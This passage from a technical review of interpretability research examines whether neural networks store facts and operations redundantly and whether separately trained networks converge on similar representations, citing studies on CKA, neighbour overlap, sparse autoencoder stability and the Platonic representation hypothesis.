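When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into deeper layers, they found at least one alternative set of layers for most facts. These sets were longer than the ones the models normally use. Each layer has its own weights, so this is stronger evidence that the means of retrieving a fact exist in several places. It still doesn't establish that there are two complete copies, because alternative sets can share layers. The finding may also explain why the best place to edit a fact is often not where other methods locate it. An edit can succeed by changing any step that the retrieval needs, wherever the fact is stored.

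### Does a network reuse an operation?

Reuse applies to operations as well as facts. A network that has to add two pairs of numbers could learn addition once and apply it to both. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested this with networks that received four two-digit numbers, a, b, c and d, and output the last two digits of a + b and of c + d. Each pair had its own input and output units. After training, they searched for the weights that each sum needed, removed the weights for one sum and tested the network on the other.

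In a feed-forward network, removing the weights for a + b cut accuracy on a + b from 100% to 20% but left accuracy on c + d at 94%. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, removing them left accuracy at 2% on a + b and 100% on c + d. Both networks had learned addition twice, although they could have learned it once and reused it. The feed-forward network received one pair at a time, and the recurrent network could do the sums one after the other.

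The networks did separate different operations to some extent. When they had to add or multiply the same inputs, they used largely different weights in the middle layers and shared more in the first and last. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are alike. This is a problem for the argument from redundancy, which implies that a network will share whatever is the same.

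They then trained a network on a series of tasks. In each task, it had to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled in a different fixed way. A new first layer could undo each scrambling, so the network could have reused all the later layers. But it shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of free ones. Sharing increased first in the output layer, which had the least capacity.

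### The price of a shared copy

A count of weights shows why spare capacity matters. Suppose an operation needs P weights and the network uses it in k places. Separate copies need kP weights. A shared copy needs P, plus r for each use to bring the inputs to it and carry the results away. Sharing saves weights only if

P + kr < kP.

In the double-addition task, each pair of numbers has 40 input units and 20 output units. An adder with one hidden layer of 100 units needs 40 × 100 + 100 × 20 = 6,000 weights. A network could connect each pair to a shared adder with a full 40 × 40 table of weights for the inputs and a 20 × 20 table for the outputs, a total of 2,000 weights per pair.

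| Weights in one adder | Number of uses | Separate copies | One shared copy with routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 2 | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 2 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 30,000 | 23,000 |

Sharing one copy of an operation is worthwhile if the operation is large or has many uses, but not if it is small and has only two. Even when sharing would save weights, a network may have room for separate copies, and ordinary training doesn't minimise the number of weights. Separate copies of the larger adder fit in a network with room for 15,000 weights, but not in one with room for only 11,000. This matches the digit experiment, in which the network began to share when its free weights ran out.

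The routing could use far fewer weights than this. Connecting each input directly to its counterpart in the adder, and each result to its output, takes only 60 non-zero weights per use. But training has to find those connections, and Csordás and colleagues suspect that this is the main obstacle, because in a standard network the same weights both move data and transform it. Learning addition a second time may be easier than learning to pass the numbers unchanged to an existing adder.

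Storing the birth cities of the 100,000 invented people, each chosen from 200 possibilities, takes about 760,000 bits, and a second copy would take as many again. One route from names to stored cities can serve every person, so it need not grow with the number of people. The pressure to share one copy should therefore be much stronger for a large body of similar facts than for a single isolated fact, which takes only about eight bits to duplicate.

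Storing the same facts twice can take less space than memorising every answer that combines them. To answer "Who is Bob's boss's best friend?", a model must look up Bob's boss and then that person's best friend. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) points out that information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction, so the model can't return to an earlier layer for the second look-up. It may need another copy of the same facts in later layers. With 1,000 people and ten relations, one table of facts takes about 1,000 × 10 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 100,000 bits. Two copies take 200,000, far less than the million bits needed to memorise every two-step answer. If the model writes down the boss's name first, it can use the same table again when it processes the new text, so one copy is enough.

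A model may fail to combine facts even when they are stored in suitable layers. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained selected layers so that the facts for the first look-up were in earlier layers than the facts for the second. The model still failed to connect invented facts unless it wrote out the intermediate step.

The same fact can appear in many languages, so researchers can test whether a model shares information between them. In the biographies experiment, adding French translations raised accuracy on English questions to about 40%, so the translations worked like rewordings. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku used many of the same internal features when asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages. The proportion of features it shared between languages was more than twice that of a smaller model. Limited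 capacity can't explain the difference, because the larger model had more room for separate copies. Larger models may be better at the routing that sharing requires, or may have learned from more text that connects the languages.

### An orderly skull and a disorderly one

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues doubt that a network's good performance is a sign that it stores information in an orderly way. They describe two ways a representation can be disorderly. It is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. The opposite is a "unified factored representation", which holds each regularity once and keeps independent factors apart.

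Their main example is a network that draws a skull. It takes the position of a pixel and outputs the pixel's colour, so its complete behaviour is a single picture. Each unit's activity is also a picture, which makes the whole network easy to inspect. The skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network with the same architecture to draw the same skull, using gradient descent from random starting weights.

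The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but their internal units show different patterns. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry runs from the early layers through the later ones, so the same weights draw both sides. Different units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth, and changing a single weight can open or close the mouth without changing the rest. The trained network's units show irregular patches with no symmetry until the output, and changing any of its weights distorts the whole skull.

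Since a rotation can hide an orderly representation, Kumar and colleagues also looked at the principal components of each layer and changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disorderly and the evolved one did not. They think the order of learning made the difference. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull, whereas gradient descent trained the network on the finished picture from the start. Gradient descent itself may not be the cause, because in an earlier study the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced larger and messier networks when its goal was to match a given Picbreeder image.

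The comparison proves that a network with perfect outputs can store a regularity twice, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in large models. Each network learned only one picture, and nothing in its training rewarded it for drawing both sides with the same weights. A network that had to draw thousands of symmetrical faces would benefit much more from sharing weights between the two sides. The evidence from language models is indirect. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it had no single procedure for counting. GPT-4 could do both, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from its answers whether it had merged the procedures or just learned more of them.

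According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), unified representations are rare among all those that solve a given problem, so we should expect disordered ones unless something steers training towards unified ones. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried to steer training this way. They trained a second network to compress and rebuild the internal activity of the first, and penalised the first when its activity was hard to compress. Networks trained with this penalty to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular and symmetrical units.

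The same penalty helped a small transformer learn division modulo 97. Such models often memorise their training examples long before they can solve new ones. With weight decay alone, a typical run took about 79,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. Adding the compression penalty made the model reach that accuracy about 12 times faster. So pressure towards a compact description can produce more orderly networks, as the argument from economy predicts, but here the researchers had to add that pressure to ordinary training. The penalty also only weakly favours storing things once, because ten identical copies of a pattern are almost as easy to compress as one.

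## Do separately trained networks agree more when their data share more information?

If redundancy makes learners converge, two networks should become more alike as their data share more information. Few studies test this directly. Most compare networks of different sizes or abilities without varying the data.

The best-known claim from such comparisons is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola put forward in 2024. They found that image networks and language models represented things more similarly as the models improved. They proposed that all data come from one underlying reality, and that capable networks approach the same statistical model of it. Researchers had already noticed a similar trend among image networks, which a 2021 paper called the "Anna Karenina scenario" (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The name comes from the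 opening of Tolstoy's novel and describes the idea that successful networks resemble each other, while unsuccessful ones differ.

The cross-modal comparison uses 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. An image network receives the pictures and a language model receives the captions. Each picture is partly redundant with its caption. For example, both may show that the subject is a bicycle, but perhaps only the picture shows the colour of the wall behind it, and only the caption gives the year.

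### Two similarity scores

Neighbour overlap measures how much two networks agree about which items are most alike. For each picture, researchers find the ten other pictures that the image network represents most similarly. They also find the ten other captions that the language model represents as closest to that picture's caption. If two of those captions belong to pictures on the first list, the overlap for that picture is 0.2. The score is the average over all pictures. Two unrelated representations of 1,024 items would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) by chance.

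Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes every pair of items into account, including those that are far apart. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be tables of the two networks' activity, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, shifted so that every column averages zero. The linear version of the score is

CKA = ‖Z₁ᵀZ₂‖² / (‖Z₁ᵀZ₁‖ × ‖Z₂ᵀZ₂‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if a rotation and a uniform change of scale turn one representation into the other. It is 0 if no unit in one network is correlated with any unit in the other.

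The bits A, B1 and B2 from the earlier examples, written as +1 or −1, show what CKA does and doesn't detect. In each case, the first network has one unit for A and one for B1.

| What the second network's units carry | CKA |
|---|---|
| A + B1 and A − B1 | 1 |
| A and three times B1 | 0.78 |
| A and A⊕B1 | 0.5 |
| A and B2 | 0.5 |

The top row compares the modular network from the earlier example with a rotated version that has only mixed units. Neither CKA nor neighbour overlap can detect a rotation, so a high score on either isn't evidence of modularity. A low score is also ambiguous. The network with A⊕B1 has exactly the same information as the first network and the one with B2 lacks half of it, but both score 0.5.

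### Varying how much is shared

In *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of shared information directly. They generated pairs of inputs from random bits, some of which appeared in both inputs and others in only one. They trained a separate network on each input to predict the same label, which always depended on eight bits. In the fully redundant case, both inputs contained all eight. They then replaced these shared bits with unshared ones, split about equally between the two inputs, until the label depended on no shared bits.

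They also made the inputs look different by passing the second one through a nonlinear transformation that lost no information. They varied the number of layers in this transformation, and trained networks with one to ten layers on its output. The network trained on the untransformed input always had one layer. For each pair of networks, they calculated CKA between every layer of one and every layer of the other, and kept the highest score.

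The highest similarity among all pairs fell as the number of unshared bits grew, at every transformation depth. It also fell as the transformation became deeper.

A simple calculation shows that CKA should fall as the number of unshared bits rises. Suppose each network represents only the relevant bits in its input, all at equal strength. With two unshared bits, each network has six shared bits and one of its own, so CKA is 6/7, or 0.86. With four unshared bits it is 0.67, with six it is 0.4, and with eight it is 0. Some decline is therefore inevitable if networks represent what their task requires. The decline is good evidence that shared information limits how similar networks can become, but weaker evidence that it leads them to adopt a common format.

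The results on network size are more directly about format. When most of the relevant bits were shared, similarity rose as the second network became deeper relative to the transformation it had to undo, presumably because a deeper network can undo more of the transformation and recover the bits in a form closer to the original. When few relevant bits were shared, extra depth no longer reliably increased similarity. Greater capacity seems to help networks find a similar format for the information they share, but it can't supply information that one of them never received.

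Tjandrasuwita and colleagues then tested large image and language models that other researchers had trained. They deleted a percentage of the characters in each Wikipedia caption and replaced a percentage of the pixels in each picture with random noise. The highest neighbour overlap between the models fell as this percentage rose.

This second experiment is less informative about learning because it damaged only the test inputs. The results show that the models' responses diverge when a picture and its caption have less in common, but not that models trained on less redundant data would develop different representations. Damaging the inputs also removes information without giving either model useful information that the other lacks. A closer test would be to train large networks from scratch on several datasets that differ only in how much information their pictures and text share.

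The experiments also suggest that better networks are not always more alike. In the fully redundant synthetic data, similarity and accuracy rose together. The correlation between them fell towards zero as the unshared bits increased, and was sometimes negative, although deeper networks were still more accurate. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found a similar contrast in real data. The correlation was 0.94 for image networks and 0.97 for audio networks on handwritten digits paired with recordings of people saying them. It ranged from −0.38 to 0.53 on four sets of videos labelled for sentiment, humour or sarcasm, where words, voice and face each contribute something different.

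### How much agreement is due to size

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons for this.

Wider layers can have higher CKA even when they share no information. If two layers of d units contain only independent random noise, their CKA on n inputs is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.5 for layers of 1,024 units and 0.8 for layers of 4,096. Activity in real networks is spread less evenly across dimensions than noise, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still grows with width. Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours and the number of items.

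The other is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600. The best of 1,600 chance results tends to be higher than the best of 144.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, then repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. They did this many times to find a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is

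(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the score is below the threshold. A CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models and measured how closely each similarity score followed the language model's performance.

| Similarity score | Correlation with performance before correction | Correlation after correction |
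|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Procrustes distance measures how far apart two representations remain after the best possible rotation. Like CKA, it depends on the overall arrangement of the items. For both measures, most of the apparent convergence with scale came from the size of the networks. The trend in neighbour overlap was unaffected, and Gröger and colleagues found the same contrast when they compared language models with video networks.

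Network size can't explain the fall in similarity in the synthetic experiment, because Tjandrasuwita and colleagues used the same range of network depths at every level of sharing. Chance matches could more plausibly explain the effect of depth, since deeper networks offered more layers to choose from. But chance matches should then also have increased with depth when the data shared little information, and the relationship between depth and similarity was much weaker in that case.

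### Which items are alike, and by how much

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods but not on global structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing neighbour overlap with CKA changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap considers only nearby items and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers the whole set of items and depends on numerical similarities.

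Separating these differences required a score that covers the whole set but ignores distances. The score chosen was the fraction of links that appear in both networks' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every item, so for 1,024 items it has 1,023 links. With the captions shuffled, two trees would share only about two links on average.

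After Gröger and colleagues' correction, all 204 pairs of models agreed more than expected by chance on both neighbours and tree links. Larger models generally agreed more on both. You et al. conclude that networks also converge on global structure, as long as it is compared by which items are related rather than by the distances between them.

The tree is less global than this conclusion suggests. It always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This may help explain why the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs. The remaining links connect separate clusters, but the overall score doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from them.

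You and colleagues next gave each shared link less weight if the two networks disagreed about its length. After putting both networks' distances on a common scale, they multiplied the link's contribution by

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the two lengths and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. A 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.91 when τ is 1, to 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and to almost nothing when τ is 0.01.

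| Strictness of the distance test | Neighbour agreement kept | Tree agreement kept |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some loss is unavoidable as the test becomes stricter, and the figures for τ = 1 suggest that the two lengths of a shared link typically differ by about 15% to 20%. Agreement this rough isn't very impressive, since distances between points in a space with many dimensions tend to be similar anyway. It is more telling that the advantage of larger models shrank as the test became stricter. Greater capability went with more agreement about which things are alike, but much less clearly with agreement about how alike they are.

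Agreement on neighbours doesn't fit neatly into the earlier ranking of convergence by the map between two representations. It requires more than holding the same information, because an arbitrary re-encoding, such as a cryptographic scrambling, would preserve the information but give every item new neighbours. But two networks can agree on every neighbour even if no linear map turns one representation into the other. The surviving evidence therefore supports the claim that networks agree on which items are similar, but not that they share a set of features.

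### Predictors of the same world

A network that predicts what happens next is closer to the learners in the argument from redundancy than one that labels pictures. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied predictive networks in five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze or handling a rope. Each system had a fixed image encoder, already trained by other researchers, and a new six-layer predictor. The predictor learned to use the encoder's recent outputs and the actions taken to predict the next output.

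Li and colleagues varied the encoder and used neighbour overlap to compare each predictor with a reference, the predictor for a small version of the image model DINOv2 after ten passes through the data. In most tasks, the predictors for two other transformer encoders, SigLIP and MAE, became more similar to the reference during training. The predictor for ResNet, a convolutional encoder, stayed much less similar.

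The similarity between the predictors doesn't seem to come mainly from the encoders, which were already somewhat alike. In most cases, the predictors were less alike than the encoders after one pass through the data, and then became more alike by the tenth. They didn't generally become more similar to their own encoders over the same period. With up to 50 passes, however, the similarity between the predictors sometimes levelled off or fell.

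The researchers also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. They trained only small adapters to translate between the two parts, then measured how often the combined system completed its task.

| First three layers | Last three layers | Success in the maze task | Success in the wall task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
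| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

The intact DINOv2 and SigLIP systems both succeeded every time in the maze task. In the wall task, DINOv2 succeeded 90% of the time and SigLIP 86%. So an adapter could often translate between predictors well enough for planning, though usually with some loss. The failures with MAE may be partly because the intact MAE system was also weaker in the wall task. The successes don't show that the predictors had the same features, because each adapter was a small nonlinear network that could reorganise the information considerably.

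All the predictors for a given task learned about the same environment, so the ResNet result suggests that shared information is not enough for convergence. But the ResNet system was also the worst planner in four of the five tasks, so it may have captured less of the relevant information. A fairer test would use a convolutional encoder that supports equally good planning.

### Agreement on individual features

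None of these comparisons tests whether individual features match. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, which represents a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They treat each direction as a possible feature. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has units, so infinitely many dictionaries can represent the activity equally well, as *PhysSAE* (2026) points out.

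A basic check of a sparse autoencoder is to train it twice on the same network, changing only its random start. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of them appeared in both runs. In *PhysSAE*, which applies sparse autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations, the best one-to-one matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35.

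Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained the tool 96 times on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features per run. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and a tenth reappeared in 5% or fewer. With more training, this last group shrank only to about 8% of features.

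The tool's design also affects how many features are stable. The main version keeps only the 64 strongest features for each input. An older version penalizes feature activity instead. In that version, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable, but it rebuilt the layer's activity less accurately.

Much of the instability seems to come from features being free to rotate. The individual unstable features differed between runs, but they lay mostly in the same group of directions. To test whether rotation could produce this pattern, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The tool found the other 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different runs can therefore find the same plane but describe it using different directions, as two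 learners can with a gear's speed and temperature.

Removing the stable features harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, while stable ones responded more often to phrases and broader meanings. This might reflect redundancy, since many words in a passage can reveal its subject while only one contains a particular fragment. But stable features were also active more than twice as often, so the tool had more examples to learn them from.

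Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the stable group largely disappeared, which means the stable features reflect something GPT-2 learned. Short descriptions could still predict the activity of the random network's features well, so a sensible-sounding description is poor evidence that a feature is real.

These studies compare dictionaries for a single network, but their results also limit what a comparison between separately trained networks can show. If two runs of the tool on the same network share only 30% of their features, we couldn't tell from a similar figure for two different networks whether the networks differ at all.

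### Could gradient descent cause the agreement?

Two networks can represent the same information in different formats, so something else has to make their formats similar. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, argue that the training method can do this. They study deep linear networks, whose layers only take weighted sums. Each layer can undo any invertible linear map applied by the previous layer, so nearly all the networks that perform a task perfectly have representations that don't match.

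In their proof, Ziyin and Chuang use the standard approximation that training in small steps on random batches of examples behaves roughly as if it also minimised the average squared gradient. Among networks that perform the task equally well, this favours those with the smallest gradients. They prove that all such networks match up to rotation and scale, even if they have different depths and widths or receive differently transformed versions of the same data.

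For example, suppose two networks with one hidden layer each must output a gear's speed S and temperature T. S and T are independent, have the same spread and come with equally noisy labels. One network receives S and T, and the other receives 4S and T. The gradient for the output weights depends on the hidden activity, and the gradient for the input weights depends on the output weights. The input weights affect both gradients only through the hidden activity they produce. Stretching S therefore doesn't change the best hidden representation, and both networks represent S and T with equal strength.

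A penalty on squared weights gives a different result because it depends on the input weights. The second network's best solution then undoes only half of the stretching in the first layer, so its hidden layer holds 2S and T. CKA between the two networks' hidden layers falls from 1 to 0.86. Such penalties are common, and Ziyin and Chuang list them among six things that break the perfect match. Another is training in infinitely small steps without random batches, which leaves the result dependent on the starting weights.

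The theorem also predicts that every hidden layer of a network will match every other. This can happen in a linear network because the middle layers have no useful computation to perform, but it describes real networks poorly, because their layers compute different things. Ziyin and Chuang themselves describe the similarity between real image and language models as weak, with a score of around 0.2.

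This explanation still depends on redundancy, because the theorem assumes that both networks receive all the same information. The match generally fails if each input also has features of its own that affect the label. Shared information makes a match possible, and the training method selects it from the many alternatives. The proof doesn't use larger capacity, a preference for simple solutions or training on many tasks, which Huh and colleagues had suggested might cause convergence.

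An experiment could separate the two causes by changing the labels. Suppose both networks receive S and T, but one is trained to output S and T and the other 4S and T. The change loses no information, so redundancy gives no reason to expect the networks to become less alike. Ziyin and Chuang's theory predicts that the second network's hidden layer will hold 4S and T, which would lower CKA to 0.75. They note that nobody had yet tested whether transforming the labels breaks the match. Researchers could also keep the data and labels fixed and vary only the weight penalty or batch size.

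### Shared human-made data

Large image and language models also agree because people made much of their data. People choose what to photograph, center the subject, and write captions about what interests them. Some of the image models in these comparisons, such as CLIP, learned from pictures paired with text. Two networks might therefore group bicycles together because photographers and writers do, rather than because bicycles are a natural category for any learner.

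A similarity score can't distinguish these possibilities. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, compare this to a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If dogs cause a state in an animal's brain, but so do horses in poor light, we can't determine from correlation alone whether the state represents dogs or something broader. Similarly, two networks may place the same pictures close together, but this doesn't show which common property they are responding to. Landau and Keren argue that researchers need to find out how the rest of the network uses a representation before they can say what it represents.

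Human-made data can't be the whole explanation, because the inputs in Tjandrasuwita and colleagues' synthetic experiment were random bits, and similarity still depended on how many of those bits the networks shared. But that experiment was very small, and human choices may account for much of the agreement between large models. Li and colleagues' simulated tasks don't rule out that possibility either, because their encoders had already learned from ordinary pictures.

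Networks might agree because the world is redundant or because people selected the data. To test this, researchers could train networks from scratch on recordings that nobody selected, such as video from a fixed camera paired with radar from the same place. If redundancy causes the agreement, these networks should agree about as much as networks trained on photographs and captions that share the same amount of information. They should agree much less if human choices are the cause, especially about the categories that people find important.

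### Similar pressures on similar learners

Supporters of the convergent abstraction hypothesis accept that redundancy can contribute to agreement between networks, but they also expect agreement to depend on similar architectures and training pressures.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* illustrates this with image classifiers. They usually agree with people about ordinary photographs, but a barely visible change can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. The classifier's representation of an apple must therefore differ from ours in ways that ordinary photographs don't reveal. Stanislav Fort and a colleague trained classifiers to give consistent answers for the same image at several resolutions. The changes needed to fool these classifiers made much more sense to people. When an image of a cloud was altered so that the classifier would label it a mountain, for instance, the cloud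 gained a dark outline and its white areas became snow.

This is evidence that redundancy in the data is not enough to produce close agreement. An ordinary photograph contains the same information at many resolutions, but standard classifiers didn't use this redundancy the way people do until their training required it. The evidence is also compatible with a weaker argument from redundancy, in which learners converge on shared information only if they have a reason to use all of it.

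A commenter on the essay objected that nearly every learner faces the pressures that matter, which are to predict well and to use few resources. If so, the two hypotheses make much the same predictions in practice. Their predictions differ only where learners face different pressures, and most comparisons so far involve networks with similar architectures and training.

An experiment that varied both the training data and the network design would separate these explanations most clearly. Researchers could train transformers and convolutional networks, with and without the requirement to be consistent across resolutions, on data with several levels of shared information. If redundancy is the main cause, similarity should depend mostly on the data, and different architectures should agree closely when everything relevant is shared. If similar pressures are the main cause, networks with different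 designs should still represent inputs differently in that case. The test inputs should include images altered to change one network's answer, because networks that rely on different cues can agree on every ordinary photograph.
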